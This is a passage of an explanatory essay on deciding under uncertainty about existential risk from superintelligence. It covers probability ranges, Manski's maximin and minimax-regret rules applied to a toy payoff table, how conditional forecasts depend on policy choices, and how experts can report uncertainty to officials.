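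The chance that a particular project prevents a catastrophe is much smaller than the risk itself. Thorstad quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who think $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. Counting only people alive today, that would save about 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. They compare small chances like this with the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 500-mile drive, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt to reduce that risk. The comparison doesn't show whether their estimate is accurate, which matters because at 1 in 10 million each life would cost $1.25 million.

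### Choosing without a single probability

Someone who can't defend any single figure can use a range instead, as CSET suggests. Philosophers call such ranges imprecise probabilities. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* gives the example of a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Some philosophers would put the chance that the next object is toothpaste at something like 10 to 80 percent.

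A range of probabilities is often enough to make a decision. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the two groups' final estimates of the risk were about 0.1 and 20 percent. A precaution that halves the risk is worth taking at every point in that range if it means giving up less than 0.05 percent of what is at stake, and at no point if it means giving up more than 10 percent. Between those two thresholds, the decision depends on where in the range the probability lies.

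The philosopher Adam Elga thinks that probability ranges can lead people to turn down free money. Suppose one bet wins $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and a second bet does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But a person whose probability for the claim is anywhere from 10 to 80 percent can't tell whether either bet is favourable, so she may refuse the first and then the second. Elga concludes that a rational person needs a single probability. A defender of ranges can answer that she should consider the two bets together, though that only helps if she knows the second is coming.

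The economist Charles Manski studies how governments make decisions under uncertainty. In *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026), he recommends using rules that need no probabilities when no probability distribution is credible. He describes two such rules. Maximin picks the act whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret finds the most each act could fall short of the best act in the same circumstances, then picks the act with the smallest such shortfall. The table applies both rules to the example of building superintelligence, with a perfect test that lowers the payoff by 2.

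| Act | If it is safe | If it is dangerous | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build at once | 10 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Test, then decide | 8 | −2 | −2 | 2 |

Maximin leads to never building, because testing could waste 2. Minimax regret leads to testing, which is also the best choice for anyone who puts the risk between 2 and 80 percent. Manski and two fellow economists have used minimax regret to compare climate policies. Climate models produce different forecasts, and modellers usually average them, often weighting every model equally without a good reason. The economists instead kept all the models and looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

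Rules like these still require some judgments of probability. If Ivan lists the possibility that the stranger will keep his promise, refusing could cost him almost $100 billion and paying could cost him only $10, so under minimax regret he should pay. He can avoid that conclusion only by deciding that the promise isn't credible enough to list. Anyone who applies the rule to superintelligence has to decide in the same way which scenarios are too implausible to include.

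### When the outcome depends on what people do

The physicist Michael Nielsen believes that superintelligence could cause human extinction but refuses to give a probability of doom. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he argues that people's choices can make doom almost inevitable or extremely unlikely. He became frustrated with the phrase "probability of doom" after hearing people at AI companies use it as though their own decisions didn't affect the outcome.

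An unconditional forecast is partly a prediction of what people will choose. Suppose the risk is 40 percent without a treaty and 5 percent with one, and a forecaster thinks governments are equally likely to sign or not. Her overall figure is 22.5 percent. A minister deciding whether to sign needs the 40 and 5 percent figures, not the overall one, because another forecaster could also say 22.5 percent and believe that the treaty would make no difference.

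The overall figure can even mislead. If the forecaster becomes 90 percent sure that governments will sign, her figure drops to 8.5 percent. If a minister concludes from this that the danger has passed and refuses to sign, the risk goes back up to 40 percent. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers makes the same point about asteroids. If people were certain to divert any large asteroid, the chance of extinction from an impact would be close to zero, but it would be foolish to conclude that nobody needs to divert them.

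The same reader thinks the problem is worse for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product, so there is no clear picture of a world without precautions. Probabilities can still help the minister compare two specific policies, one with a treaty and one without, even if nobody can say what would happen without any precautions, so the reader goes too far in concluding that they are useless here.

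Extreme unconditional forecasts include extreme predictions about what people will do. Someone who is 99.9 percent sure of doom has to be almost certain that governments won't agree on an effective ban. Nielsen sees "a type of hubris in pessimism", since people easily confuse not knowing a solution with there being none. In the 1970s many expected population growth to end in catastrophe, but urbanization, birth control and better food production slowed the growth or made it easier to cope with. Very low forecasts can rest on a similar assumption. Someone may put the risk at 0.1 percent because she expects engineers to solve the problem, but the engineers may not try very hard if everyone believes her forecast.

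Even a correct forecast may not help people decide. Harford retells a story about planners at a large mainframe maker who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their figures might have been accurate, but they hadn't asked whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Likewise, a government that knew the exact chance of doom would still need to know what would cause it.

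### How to report the uncertainty

Manski calls it incredible certitude when experts state firm conclusions that their evidence can't support. In one form, dueling certitudes, people make contradictory predictions from different assumptions and state each as if it were certain. He sees this in two American reports on climate change from 2025. One, by five scientists known as contrarians, stressed the cost of cutting emissions and played down the damage from warming. The other, from the National Academies, described the damage but left out the cost and didn't discuss the contrarians' research. Neither report weighed the costs against the benefits. Claims of 99.9 percent doom and 99.99 percent safety are a clear case of dueling certitudes.

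Experts often say their audience demands a single number rather than a range. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) recalls the econometrician Jerry Hausman telling him at a 1988 conference, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." Manski found little evidence that the public in general can't cope with uncertainty. He thinks false precision does harm because officials who believe they already know the answer don't see the value of new research or of diversifying across several policies.

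He suggests that the US Congressional Budget Office, which predicts what proposed laws will cost, should publish a low and a high figure for each one. In 2017 the office predicted that a health care bill would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It admitted that the estimate was uncertain but didn't say by how much. It could have given a range, with a 10 percent chance that the result would fall below it and a 10 percent chance that it would fall above. If Congress insisted on a single number, the office could choose one within the range by a fixed convention.

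Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, adds that conclusions based on weak assumptions can win wide agreement, while those that need strong assumptions divide people. An AI expert could therefore start with the range of probabilities that follows from assumptions nearly everyone accepts, which may be very wide, and then show how each further assumption narrows it. Readers could then see which assumption takes someone from, say, 10 percent to 99.9 percent.

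Numbers given without explanation can confuse people too. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. In the example with payoffs of +10 and −100, a 15 percent risk is too high to justify building. Experts can prevent some of this confusion by stating the event, the deadline and the policies they assume, and by saying whether the decision would change anywhere within their range.

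Officials sometimes have to give a yes or no answer. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains the European Food Safety Authority's approach, discusses decision-makers who want to be told whether something is safe rather than given a probability. "Safe" implies an acceptable level of certainty, and once someone defines that level, experts can give a plain answer. A government could define a new AI system as safe if its experts were at least 95 percent sure that the chance of a catastrophe was below one in a million. The experts might often have to say they can't call it safe, which is not the same as calling it dangerous.

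Sometimes nobody knows what will happen, and officials can say so without sounding reassuring. A National Academies summary of a talk by Manski cites a message that the US National Weather Service sent in August 2017, as Hurricane Harvey began to flood southeast Texas. The Service called the event "unprecedented" and said that "all impacts are unknown". People in Texas could take that as a reason to prepare for the worst without being told that it was 99.9 percent certain.
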